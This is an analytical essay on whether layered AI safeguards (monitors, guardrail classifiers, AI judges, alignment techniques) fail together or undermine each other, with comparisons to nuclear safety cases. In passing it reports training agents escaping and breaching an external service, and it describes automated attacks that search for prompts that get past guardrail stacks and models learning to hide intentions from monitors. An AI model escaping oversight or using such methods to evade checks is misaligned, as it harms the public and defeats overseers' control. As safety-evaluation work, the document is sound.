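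The two periods add up to an hour. The agent may still be working during that time, so the remaining security barriers have to hold for the full hour. An analyst can treat this as a race, like the one between the reactor's trip and the runaway.

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken another half-hour to decide, a pause would have come in time. But agents in a recording cannot react to being watched or interrupted, so the replay tests detection but not what happens afterwards. OpenAI also expanded the monitoring in response to this incident, so detecting it in a replay is weaker evidence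 that the monitors would detect the next one.

A real incident in September provides some evidence about the rest of the sequence. A configuration error let a model in training reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

In OpenAI's monitoring, probes screen much of the activity, and an AI reviewer examines whatever they flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes pass, to check what they miss. If the reviewer found three problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in total. The estimate would leave out any problems the reviewer also missed. Activity from the most advanced training runs skips the probes and goes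 straight to the reviewer.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI treats a full safety case as something to work towards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal covers training but not the use of finished models.

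One of the proposal's rules addresses an interaction between safeguards. Monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If the automated graders that assign rewards could also read it, training might teach the model to hide those signs. The rule therefore keeps the reasoning from the graders, so that training meant to improve the model's behaviour does not weaken the monitors.

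The proposal's automatic pause could create a different interaction. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, that a training run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Acknowledging an alert would therefore prevent the automatic pause, even if the person had not yet understood the problem. A developer could test this by measuring how often staff acknowledge alerts that should have led to a pause. 卜 also reports that someone outside the training team has to look for gaps in the safety case and write a dissent, which would be a natural place to raise the issue. Neither news report mentions testing a later safeguard after an earlier one has acted.

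OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a test that comes closer to this. During training and again before release, the company evaluates how reliably monitors detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Repeating the test could show whether training has made the monitors less effective. OpenAI also says it evaluates whether its "combined protections are sufficient" at each stage of development. A reviewer checking that claim would want to see how well the monitors and sandboxes perform against agents that another safeguard has already blocked.

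## What happens when AI guardrails are combined

A developer can check whether guardrails catch each other's misses by running them on the same harmful cases and measuring the share that gets past all of them, called the joint miss rate. This rate shows whether the guardrails tend to miss the same cases. It can't show whether one guardrail changes how another behaves, because each runs alone during the test. To find that out, the developer has to connect them as they would be in service. Researchers published experiments of both kinds in 2026.

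### Misses shared by rules and AI judges

An AI agent that controls other software can do serious damage with a single command, such as deleting a database. Some developers therefore check each action before the agent carries it out. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared five such guardrails on 1,119 actions labelled "allow", "warn" or "block". The 560 labelled "block" were the harmful cases.

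One guardrail was a rule layer, a program that searched the text of an action for 174 patterns without using an AI model. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose chat models that read the action and gave a verdict. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
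| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |

Opus alone let 59 harmful actions through. Adding Haiku as a second judge cut that to 29, while adding the rule layer instead cut it to seven. A developer who chose the second guardrail by its miss rate when tested alone would have picked Haiku. Individual test results also pointed to the wrong backup among Knight and Leveson's programs.

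Improving one guardrail can also leave the combined system no better. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4 to 10.0 per cent. The new rules caught nothing that any set of three judges had missed, because they mostly matched actions that were also easy for the judges to catch.

### How many independent layers two judges are worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of harmful cases, they all miss the same case with probability gⁿ. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

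n = ln P / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g, Yang uses the geometric mean of the guardrails' separate miss rates, which for two guardrails is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus each miss 0.105 and jointly miss 0.052, so

n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3

The second judge therefore adds about a third of a layer. The rule layer and Opus together count as 2.06 layers rather than two because they missed the same cases slightly less often than they would have if their misses were independent.

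The value of n is harder to interpret when one guardrail is much better than the other. Suppose one misses 1 per cent of harmful cases, the other misses 25 per cent, and the weaker one also misses every case the stronger one misses. The weaker guardrail adds no protection, yet g is 0.05 and n is 1.5. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value of n beside each result. For Haiku and Opus that value is 1.0, so their n of 1.3 represents a small gain.

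### Counting referrals to a person

The guardrails could also return "review", which refers the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while each of the other guardrails did it for 17 or fewer. GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 per cent of harmful actions if referrals count as catches, easily the best result in the group, but 9.8 per cent if they count as misses, which is typical of the group.

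Five of Yang's conclusions depended on whether referrals counted as catches, and each time counting them made GPT-5.5 look better. For example, adding it to the three Anthropic judges seemed to stop 21 more harmful actions, but eight of those were referrals. GPT-5.5 also seemed to overlap less with the Anthropic judges than they did with one another, but about half of that difference disappeared when referrals counted as misses.

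Neither rule is right for every service. A referral stops a harmful action only if a reviewer is available and rejects the action, and the study had no human reviewers. A judge that refers many actions may also make the reviewer slower or less careful, an interaction that neither way of counting measures.

### What the rule layer's good result depends on

Yang had developed the rule layer in an earlier project, which also produced the three collections of actions. The project team had added rules whenever a case in the largest collection exposed a gap, and the rule layer missed only 6.1 per cent of the harmful actions in that collection. It missed 52.9 per cent in a collection that the team had kept separate, which covered subjects such as cloud services and databases. Even if a rule layer fails independently of a judge, one that misses half of all harmful actions would let through about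 half of what the judge misses.

Yang also tested the safeguards on another research team's collection of risky commands. The rule layer missed 431 of 558, and the three judges each missed between 336 and 407. Pairings of the rule layer with a judge were only about midway between independence and complete overlap, so the near-perfect result in the table may not carry over to other kinds of action.

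Yang does not claim to have proved independence, even for the original collections. Before collecting the final judge verdicts, Yang set a limit on how strong the association could be, and no rule-and-judge pair met it. In most cases there were too few joint misses to settle the question. The reason the judges overlap is also unclear. Some actions are probably hard for any judge, but estimates of how much of the overlap this explains range from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method.

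The most important limitation is that nobody adapted the actions to get past the guardrails. An attacker could keep searching for an action that every guardrail misses, and one may be enough. The 1.3 per cent figure therefore describes these 560 actions and is a poor guide to how long an attacker would need to find one.

Yang's records also show that an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches of actions meant for Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field recording which model had answered. A safety case that cites a joint miss rate needs the same record, because replacing one judge could change how often the judges miss the same actions.

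### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap in Yang's study. A judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek overlapped with GPT-5.5 and the Anthropic judges about as much as the Anthropic judges overlapped with one another.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same with a different task. They asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together. The judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

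Across a larger set of six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. Leading models had much less in common with smaller open models, with an average correlation of only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues estimate how much independent information n judges provide with

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide as much as 1.4 independent ones. This measures the evidence in a set of votes, so it is not comparable with Yang's 1.3, which describes how often every guardrail misses.

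Adding five smaller models to the six leading ones raised the information they provided from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. The smaller models could be more useful as guardrails if any one of them can block an action, since a single correct judge is then enough to stop a harmful one, but they would probably also block more harmless actions.

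Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the high correlation. If a case has the wrong answer marked as correct, good judges will all appear to be wrong. If 3 per cent of the answers in the key were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently 5 per cent of the time, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key hardly changed their estimate for ten votes from smaller models, but those models were right only 63 per cent of the time, so a few mistakes in the key would matter less. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that systematic mistakes in the key could distort the results.

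Other studies have found correlated errors in different tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although GPT-4o is now an old model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between chat models and a different kind of AI judge built for making decisions. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct grades, but the data could not show which were responsible. Yang recommends choosing guardrails that work by different mechanisms, but two AI models of different designs may not be different enough.

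When any one of several guardrails can block an action, the most useful figure is how often all of them are wrong at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items in a text-classification test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one in the whole test.

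According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), another study has proved that correlations between pairs of judges cannot determine how often all the judges miss the same case. Suppose that three guardrails each miss 10 per cent of harmful cases and that every pair jointly misses 4 per cent. All three could miss the same 4 per cent, or each pair could miss a different 4 per cent, with the third guardrail always catching what the other two missed. The joint miss rate of all three could therefore be anything from 0 to 4 per cent, so the developer has to measure it directly.

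### Seven guardrails around one model

In all these studies, each judge worked alone, so no guardrail could affect another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, also tested guardrails connected in a stack. They put seven guardrails around two open models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Vicuna was the main subject because attacks on it often succeed, which leaves enough failures to study. The last column gives the number of harmless requests that Vicuna left unanswered with each guardrail added separately. Without any guardrail, it refused eight.

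| Guardrail | How it works | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 8 |
| Token check | Blocks text with an unusual pattern of tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text | 8 |
| Early probe | Looks for signs of harm in the first layers of the model's internal activity | 15 |
| Middle probe | Does the same in the middle layers | 26 |
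| Guard model | Uses a separate AI model to check the request and the answer | 26 |
| Altered-copy vote | Sends the model four altered copies of the request and returns an answer from the majority | 20 |
| Safety instruction | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 39 |

Researchers had already shown that attackers can defeat sequences of guardrails. Alotaibi and Ahmed wanted to know how far the guardrails' failures overlap, and they separated this into three questions:

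- If an attacker adapts to each guardrail separately, do the same harmful requests succeed against each one?
- Do two guardrails let through the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the whole stack?

The answers can differ because a prompt that gets past one guardrail may be stopped by another.

For the first question, Alotaibi and Ahmed used an automated attack that searches partly at random for a prompt that gets a harmful request answered. They ran it three times against each guardrail, with 100 harmful requests each time. The guard model stopped nearly everything. For any two of the other guardrails, the correlation between the requests that succeeded was between 0.49 and 0.65, which looks like strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

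When the attack was run three times against Vicuna with no guardrails, the correlation between runs averaged 0.62. The highest correlation for a pair of guardrails was only 0.026 above this, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A second control, which allowed for some harmful requests being easier than others to get answered, removed 71 per cent of the association. The guardrails fail on many of the same requests mainly because Vicuna itself is easily made to answer them.

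For the second question, every guardrail received the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them, while the likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none. These last two agreed perfectly because both passed on whatever Vicuna answered, so their agreement doesn't show that they share a weakness.

A guardrail can block many prompts but add little protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those attacks would have failed without it. Alotaibi and Ahmed could tell only because they had also sent the prompts to the unguarded model.

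### Refusals that only the full stack produced

Any guardrail in the combined stack could stop a request. When the guardrails were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, so a developer would expect the stack to refuse those 60. It refused those and 23 more that no guardrail had refused alone, for a total of 83. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the expected refusal rate based on the separate tests was 90 per cent, but the stack refused 398 requests.

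This is good evidence of interaction because both tests used the same requests and neither involved an attack. Vicuna's answers vary slightly between runs, and when Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 attack prompts, 6.3 per cent of the answers had different wording. Such small variations are unlikely to turn 23 of the remaining 40 requests into refusals while leaving all of the original 60 refused.

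Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to the safety instruction and the altered-copy vote. The instruction makes Vicuna more inclined to refuse, and the vote has it answer altered text, so the two together may cause refusals that neither causes alone. They also suggest that the probes read internal activity that these guardrails have already changed. This explanation fits less well with their description of the stack, in which the probes check the original request first.

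Without the guard model, the stack still refused 82 harmless requests, compared with 56 predicted, so the guard model is not the main cause of the excess refusals. Running only the safety instruction and the vote on the same 100 requests would test the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, the interaction resembles the one between the reactor's trip and its relief valve, because each guardrail works as designed but one changes what the other has to handle.

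The tests on Llama 2 could not confirm the result. The model refused half of the harmless requests without any guardrails, and the separate tests already implied that the stack would refuse all 100, and it did.

### A gap that repeated attacks could explain

Alotaibi and Ahmed's result for harmful requests is less convincing. Too few attacks succeeded with the guard model in place for the comparison to be informative, so they also tested the other six guardrails without it. Attacks on this stack succeeded for 57 per cent of harmful requests. When they tested the six guardrails separately, attacks succeeded against every one of them for only 47 per cent of requests. They conclude that combined guardrails interact in a way that makes the stack weaker than the separate results suggest.

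However, the two figures come from different searches. A request counts towards the 47 per cent only if six separate searches all succeed, whereas the attack on the stack needs only one search to succeed. Because the search is partly random, some requests will fail in one of the six by chance, so the separate results will make the stack look stronger than it is.

The size of this effect can be estimated from the runs with no guardrails. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the correlation between runs is r, the probability that two runs both succeed is

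p² + r p(1 − p) = 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

Without guardrails, one run succeeds for 74 per cent of requests and two runs both succeed for 67 per cent, so interactions between guardrails can't explain the gap of 7 percentage points. The estimate for six runs also needs an assumption about how difficulty varies between requests. The table uses a beta distribution, a common choice for probabilities.

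| What the attacker faces | Success in one run against the whole set | Success in every separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token check | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Two probes | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Middle probe and safety instruction | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Token check and altered-copy vote | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| No guardrails, two runs (calculated) | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Six guardrails | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| No guardrails, six runs (calculated) | 0.74 | 0.56 |

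The gaps for the four pairs are between 7 and 9 points, about what random variation alone would produce. Even the likelihood filter and the token check, which together blocked only seven of the 800 attack prompts and so had almost no opportunity to interact, have a gap of 7 points. For six runs, random variation could produce a gap of about 18 points, more than the 10 that Alotaibi and Ahmed measured.

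The result for Llama 2 has the same problem. Attacks on the six-guardrail stack succeeded for 6.3 per cent of requests, compared with 1.3 per cent in the separate runs. With no guardrails, one run succeeded for about 15 per cent of requests, and by the same calculation, six runs would all succeed for about 1 per cent. That estimate is rough because the correlation between runs on Llama 2 varied widely.

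These results don't rule out an interaction between the guardrails under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed used run-to-run variation as a control for their first question, but they compared the two success rates directly when they tested the stack. A fairer test would be to save a set of attack prompts and send it to each guardrail and to the stack, as they did with the harmless requests.

The paper's advice to test the whole stack still holds, because the separate results poorly predicted the stack's performance, whatever the reason. Multiplying the six separate success rates would have given an even worse estimate, with attacks succeeding for only 14 per cent of requests.

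The extra guardrails achieved little in the tests. With the altered-copy vote alone, attacks succeeded for 65 per cent of requests. Adding the other five guardrails reduced this by only about 7 percentage points and raised the number of harmless requests refused from 20 to 82. None of the four pairs performed better than its stronger guardrail alone.

The guard model was much more effective, letting only 3 per cent of attacks succeed. But a second automated attack succeeded 19 per cent of the time using about a thirtieth as many prompts. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have overestimated the stack's best guardrail.

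A guardrail may also weaken the model's own refusals. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 42 of the 100 attack prompts in one set when unguarded, and to 53 with the altered-copy vote. Perhaps the alterations make Llama 2 less likely to recognise a harmful request, so it answers most of the copies. The difference could easily be due to chance, though, and on Vicuna the vote reduced the number of harmful answers.

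These percentages come from tests of two small, old models against single-message attacks. Current services use much more capable models and different guardrails, so a developer should not expect 23 extra refusals per 100 requests. The method also works only if the guardrails fail fairly often, because when hardly any attack succeeds, as with the full stack on Llama 2, there are too few failures to compare.

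### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also rely on alignment techniques, ways of training or designing an AI system to behave as intended. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether several of these techniques would fail together.

They consider seven general conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to bear the technique's cost.
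- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A system learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow harmful task makes a system behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

They then judge which of these could defeat each of seven techniques.

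| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Rewards answers that people prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Rewards answers that an AI model prefers | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | Trains a capable model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | 6 |
| Debate | Has two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Changes the model's internal representation of ideas such as honesty | 2 |
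| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, and they share five weaknesses. All three depend on someone or something judging the model's work, so they are all at risk of failing if the work is too difficult to judge. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on only these three is risky, and that research should favour techniques with different weaknesses, even if some of those fail more often individually. They see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one definite weakness, although nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

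Showing that safety techniques could fail together does not show how likely they are to do so. A condition that could defeat several techniques may not defeat all of them every time it arises, so two techniques can share a weakness and still be worth combining.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and some of their ratings are debatable. For example, they rate iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion but write elsewhere that it may be prone to both. They also chose which techniques and conditions to include, so the number of weaknesses does not measure risk.

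Listing each technique's weaknesses separately also leaves out how one technique might affect another. Dung and Mai worry that representation engineering, when combined with further training, could teach a system to deceive more effectively. If debate then depended on detecting deception, representation engineering would have made that detection harder, even though the two techniques have few weaknesses in common.

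## Reviewing a claim that safeguards do not undermine each other

A reviewer, such as a regulator or a manager deciding whether to release an AI model, has to accept or reject the argument that a set of safeguards is good enough. The claim that "the safeguards do not undermine each other" is too broad for a reviewer to check. The plant owner or developer can make it manageable by dividing it into four narrower claims, each with its own evidence.

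| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards share no uncontrolled cause of failure | A pairwise matrix that includes power, data and people, and a calculation or joint test that covers every shared cause in it | A shared part or data source missing from the calculation, or more joint failures than it predicts |
| Each safeguard works in the conditions the others create | Tests or simulations that start from the state an earlier safeguard leaves, including when it acts late or by mistake | A state that one safeguard can produce and the next cannot handle |
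| The evidence covers the order and settings in service | Test records that match the live versions, thresholds, delays and sequence | A difference that could change the result |
| Changes trigger a new check | A list of triggers, a person with authority to stop a release, and records of past rechecks | An earlier change that went live without a recheck |

Because of the word "uncontrolled" in the first claim, two safeguards may share a temperature transmitter if the owner has included its failure in the analysis and can tolerate the result. The chemical reactor could satisfy the first claim in this way and still fail the second, because the trip's solvent can overwhelm a relief valve sized for gas.

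The fact that nobody has reported an interaction supports claims that safeguards do not undermine each other only if someone ran a test that could have revealed one. Years of successful bench tests on the relief valve would not count, because the valve is tested alone.

### Independence "as far as practicable"

Nuclear regulators do not demand complete independence between safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sets out five levels of defence in its design standard, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*. The first level is sound design, which prevents faults. The second is control systems that correct small deviations, and the third is safety systems that deal with the accidents designers planned for. The fourth limits more severe accidents, and the fifth is the emergency response to a release of radioactive material.

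The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, uses the same five levels. It asks in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) that the levels be independent of one another "as far as practicable".

Training slides from the IAEA (2024) mainly emphasize separating the third level from the fourth, which has to work after the third has failed. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, say that equipment for severe accidents must be independent, "to the extent practicable", of equipment for more frequent accidents. It must also work in the environment that a severe accident creates. These two requirements correspond to the first two claims in the table.

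An owner can keep a dependency between safeguards, but a reviewer should expect the safety case to name it and explain why removing it is impracticable. If the safety case for a complicated plant lists no remaining dependencies, the search for them was probably poor.

ONR describes each level as compensating when the one before it fails. Like LOPA's independence rules, this wording directs attention to failures and away from problems that safeguards cause when they work as intended. Under other ONR principles, which cover part of this gap, owners should physically demonstrate that equipment can do its job under the conditions and within the time that the safety case assumes.

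ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft of the next version, also tells inspectors that a safety system's alarms should not reset themselves. This would stop the reactor's alarm from clearing while the solvent briefly cools the mixture. Under another draft principle, the normal operation of a plant's control systems should not push a safety system beyond its limits, but this does not cover one safety system overloading another.

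The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a method for checking that the five levels of defence are complete. Reviewers consider what could threaten each safety function and the mechanisms that could produce the threat. They could also use this method to check for interactions, by including the responses of other safeguards among the mechanisms.

### Limits on reliability claims

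Regulators also have to deal with joint failures that are too rare to measure. ONR does this by limiting the reliability that an owner can normally claim, however good the calculation looks. The 2014 principles give the limits for common-cause failure, and ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, gives the limits for software.

| What the owner is claiming for | Lowest failure probability ONR normally accepts, per demand |
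|---|---|
| Common-cause failure of redundant or diverse equipment in a simple system | 1 in 100,000 |
| The same, in a complex or novel system | 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, for example |
| A single computer-based safety system, with full justification | 1 in 10,000 |
| A computer-based system without a robust justification | About 3 in 10 |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems together, in one accident sequence | About 1 in 10 |

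Suppose an owner installs three identical pumps, any of which can cool the reactor, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the three failure rates gives one joint failure in a billion demands, but under ONR's limit the owner can claim no better than one in 100,000. A fourth identical pump would not improve the claim, so an owner who needs a better figure has to add a separate safety measure that works differently.

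ONR is stricter about software because software is too complex for the usual methods of estimating reliability, and one programming error can affect every copy. The figure of 1 in 10,000 also has to hold with 95 to 99 per cent confidence. Establishing that by testing alone would take about 30,000 to 46,000 failure-free trials. Where a plant needs diverse systems for its most important safety functions and one system is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

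The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI guardrails, which are also software and often individually weak. If three control systems each fail three times in ten, multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.027 chance that all three fail together. ONR tells inspectors to be wary of adding up small credits like this, because it is hard to determine whether the programs would fail together. It limits the combined claim to a failure probability of about 0.1 unless the owner justifies each system as rigorously as a safety system.

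An owner could object that these limits are partly judgement, as ONR acknowledges for the figure of 1 in 100,000. The same limit applies to a thoroughly understood system and to one for which it is barely justified. Some owners may also assume they can claim the limit automatically, although ONR expects evidence for any claim about common-cause failure. But removing the limit would still leave a judgement, because an analyst who multiplies the three pumps' failure rates is judging that nothing connects them. That judgement is not visible in the resulting figure of one in a billion. ONR allows for a better figure if data and methods improve enough to support one.

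A more serious weakness is that safeguards can undermine each other even when they work correctly, as the reactor's trip and relief valve can, and a limit on failure rates does not prevent this.

The limit of 1 in 100,000 may not last. The 2026 draft keeps the principle that common causes limit reliability, however many duplicates a plant has, but gives no number. In explaining the revision, ONR (2026) describes separating the main expectations from detailed guidance, so a number could reappear in the guidance. The public consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target for the final version. Until then, the 2014 edition and its limit remain in use.

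### A checklist of reasons the argument might fail

AI developers have no such limits to follow. As Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out, no engineering standard tells the developer of an advanced AI system how much safety work is enough. They offer a checklist of defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. Three of its questions concern interactions:

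- Has the developer assessed risks from interactions between the AI system and the infrastructure around it?
- Has the developer tested for unintended consequences when someone optimises one part of the system, or when unexpected behaviour emerges?
- Are the assumptions in separate safety cases compatible?

The question about assumptions is probably the most useful for layered guardrails. The refusal-training team might assume that the output classifier will catch answers to disguised requests, while the classifier team assumes that the model will already have refused them. Each team's safety case could look reasonable, but neither would cover disguised requests. Another checklist question is whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout, which would reveal if two teams had tested against different definitions of "harmful".

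Barrett and colleagues wrote the checklist for cases where the developer claims that an AI system is unable to help with serious cyberattacks. Safeguards hardly feature in such arguments, so a reviewer has to adapt the questions to claims about safeguards. The questions are also easy to answer too generously. A developer could say it had checked for unintended consequences after almost any test, so the reviewer should ask what state the system was in when the test began.

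The method's rules for handling doubts favour caution. If investigators confirm a defeater, the claim it challenges becomes unsupported or false, depending on the type of defeater. If they can neither confirm it nor rule it out, the claim still counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it. A reviewer can therefore withhold approval without proving that two safeguards conflict.

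Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer would have to be in each part of an argument. For 95 per cent confidence in a fragment with seven parts, the developer needs about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part. Multiplying the seven confidences gives this figure if the doubts are independent. Adding the doubts gives the same figure, since seven doubts of 0.7 per cent make 4.9 per cent. Adding is safer in a review of interactions because the total doubt cannot exceed the sum, whether or not the parts depend on one another. For the four claims in the first table, 95 per cent confidence overall would allow an average doubt of only 1.25 per cent each. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find such confidence very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

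They recommend that people who did not build the safety case search it for defeaters, first people inside the company and then outsiders, because those who built it want it to succeed. In one case they cite, outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

### Three claims about an AI assistant

Suppose a developer protects an AI assistant with four safeguards. An input classifier blocks suspicious requests, refusal training teaches the model to decline others, and an output classifier blocks harmful answers. The service also bans an account after three classifier blocks. The developer submits three claims, with figures invented for this example.

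One claim is that the input classifier does not affect how the later safeguards treat the requests it passes. The design documents show that it either blocks a request or passes the text on unchanged. The classifiers at the start and end have separate time limits, so a slow first check cannot make the service skip the last one. The developer also ran 2,000 of the passed requests with the input classifier on and off, holding the random choices in the model's answers constant, and got identical answers and verdicts. The reviewer can accept this claim, but it does not show that the two classifiers catch different requests. If the developer trained both on the same examples, the reviewer should also ask how often both miss the same request.

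The developer also claims that the output classifier catches 95 per cent of harmful answers. The evidence comes from answers from a version of the model without refusal training. In deployment, the input classifier and refusal training stop most of the obviously harmful requests, so the harmful answers that remain may be harder to recognise. The claim could be true, but the test did not reproduce these conditions.

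The reviewer should ask for a combined test. The developer could send 10,000 attack prompts through the whole service, with the output classifier set to flag harmful answers but not block them. Suppose 300 prompts produce harmful answers. A classifier that caught 95 per cent would miss 15 of them. If it misses 60, it catches only 80 per cent, and four times as many harmful answers would reach users. A further test with blocking switched on should let testers change their approach after each block, as a real attacker would.

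The remaining claim, that bans stop users from searching for a way past the classifiers, is too strong. The service counts only the requests that a classifier blocks. If each request has the same chance p of a block, the average number that get through before the third block is

3(1 − p)/p

Bans are least useful against people who have learned to evade the classifiers. If the classifiers block 90% of a user's requests, the user gets an average of one-third of a request through before being banned. If the user finds a disguise that lowers the block rate to 10%, the average rises to 27 requests.

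The developer should weaken the claim to say only that the service closes an account after three blocks. It should not claim that bans protect against requests that both classifiers miss. It also should not claim that bans keep users off the service unless it has evidence that banned users can't open new accounts.

### Updates that reopen the review

ONR's 2014 principles call for inspecting or revalidating equipment after any event that might have made it less reliable. The 2026 draft lists changes that should lead an owner to update a safety case, including modifications, incidents, new research, ageing equipment and changes in the surroundings. An AI developer needs a similar list that links each kind of update to the claims it could affect.

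| Update | Claim to reopen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The input classifier starts adding a warning to borderline requests | It does not affect the later safeguards | The model no longer receives the user's original text |
| The developer retrains the model to refuse more requests | The output classifier's catch rate | The remaining harmful answers may be harder to recognise |
| The developer changes the output classifier's threshold | The catch rate and the effect of bans | The classifier catches a different share of answers, and users reach the ban limit sooner or later |
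| The ban limit rises from three blocks to five | The effect of bans | The user blocked one time in ten gets 45 requests through on average instead of 27 |
| Somebody publishes a new jailbreak | The catch rate | The attacks have changed even though the service has not |

Some developers patch their safeguards daily and could not bring back skilled testers each time. They could instead run a saved set of harmful answers through each new version of the output classifier and stop the release if it catches noticeably fewer. This would detect a large drop, but it would be weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new attacks, and the developer might gradually tune the classifier to the saved set. The reviewer should therefore give the approval an expiry date and require a new combined test before renewing it.

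A change can also happen without anyone deciding to make it, like the unannounced switch to an older model in Yang's study. The service should compare its live versions and settings with the approved ones automatically, and alert the owner of the safety case when they differ.
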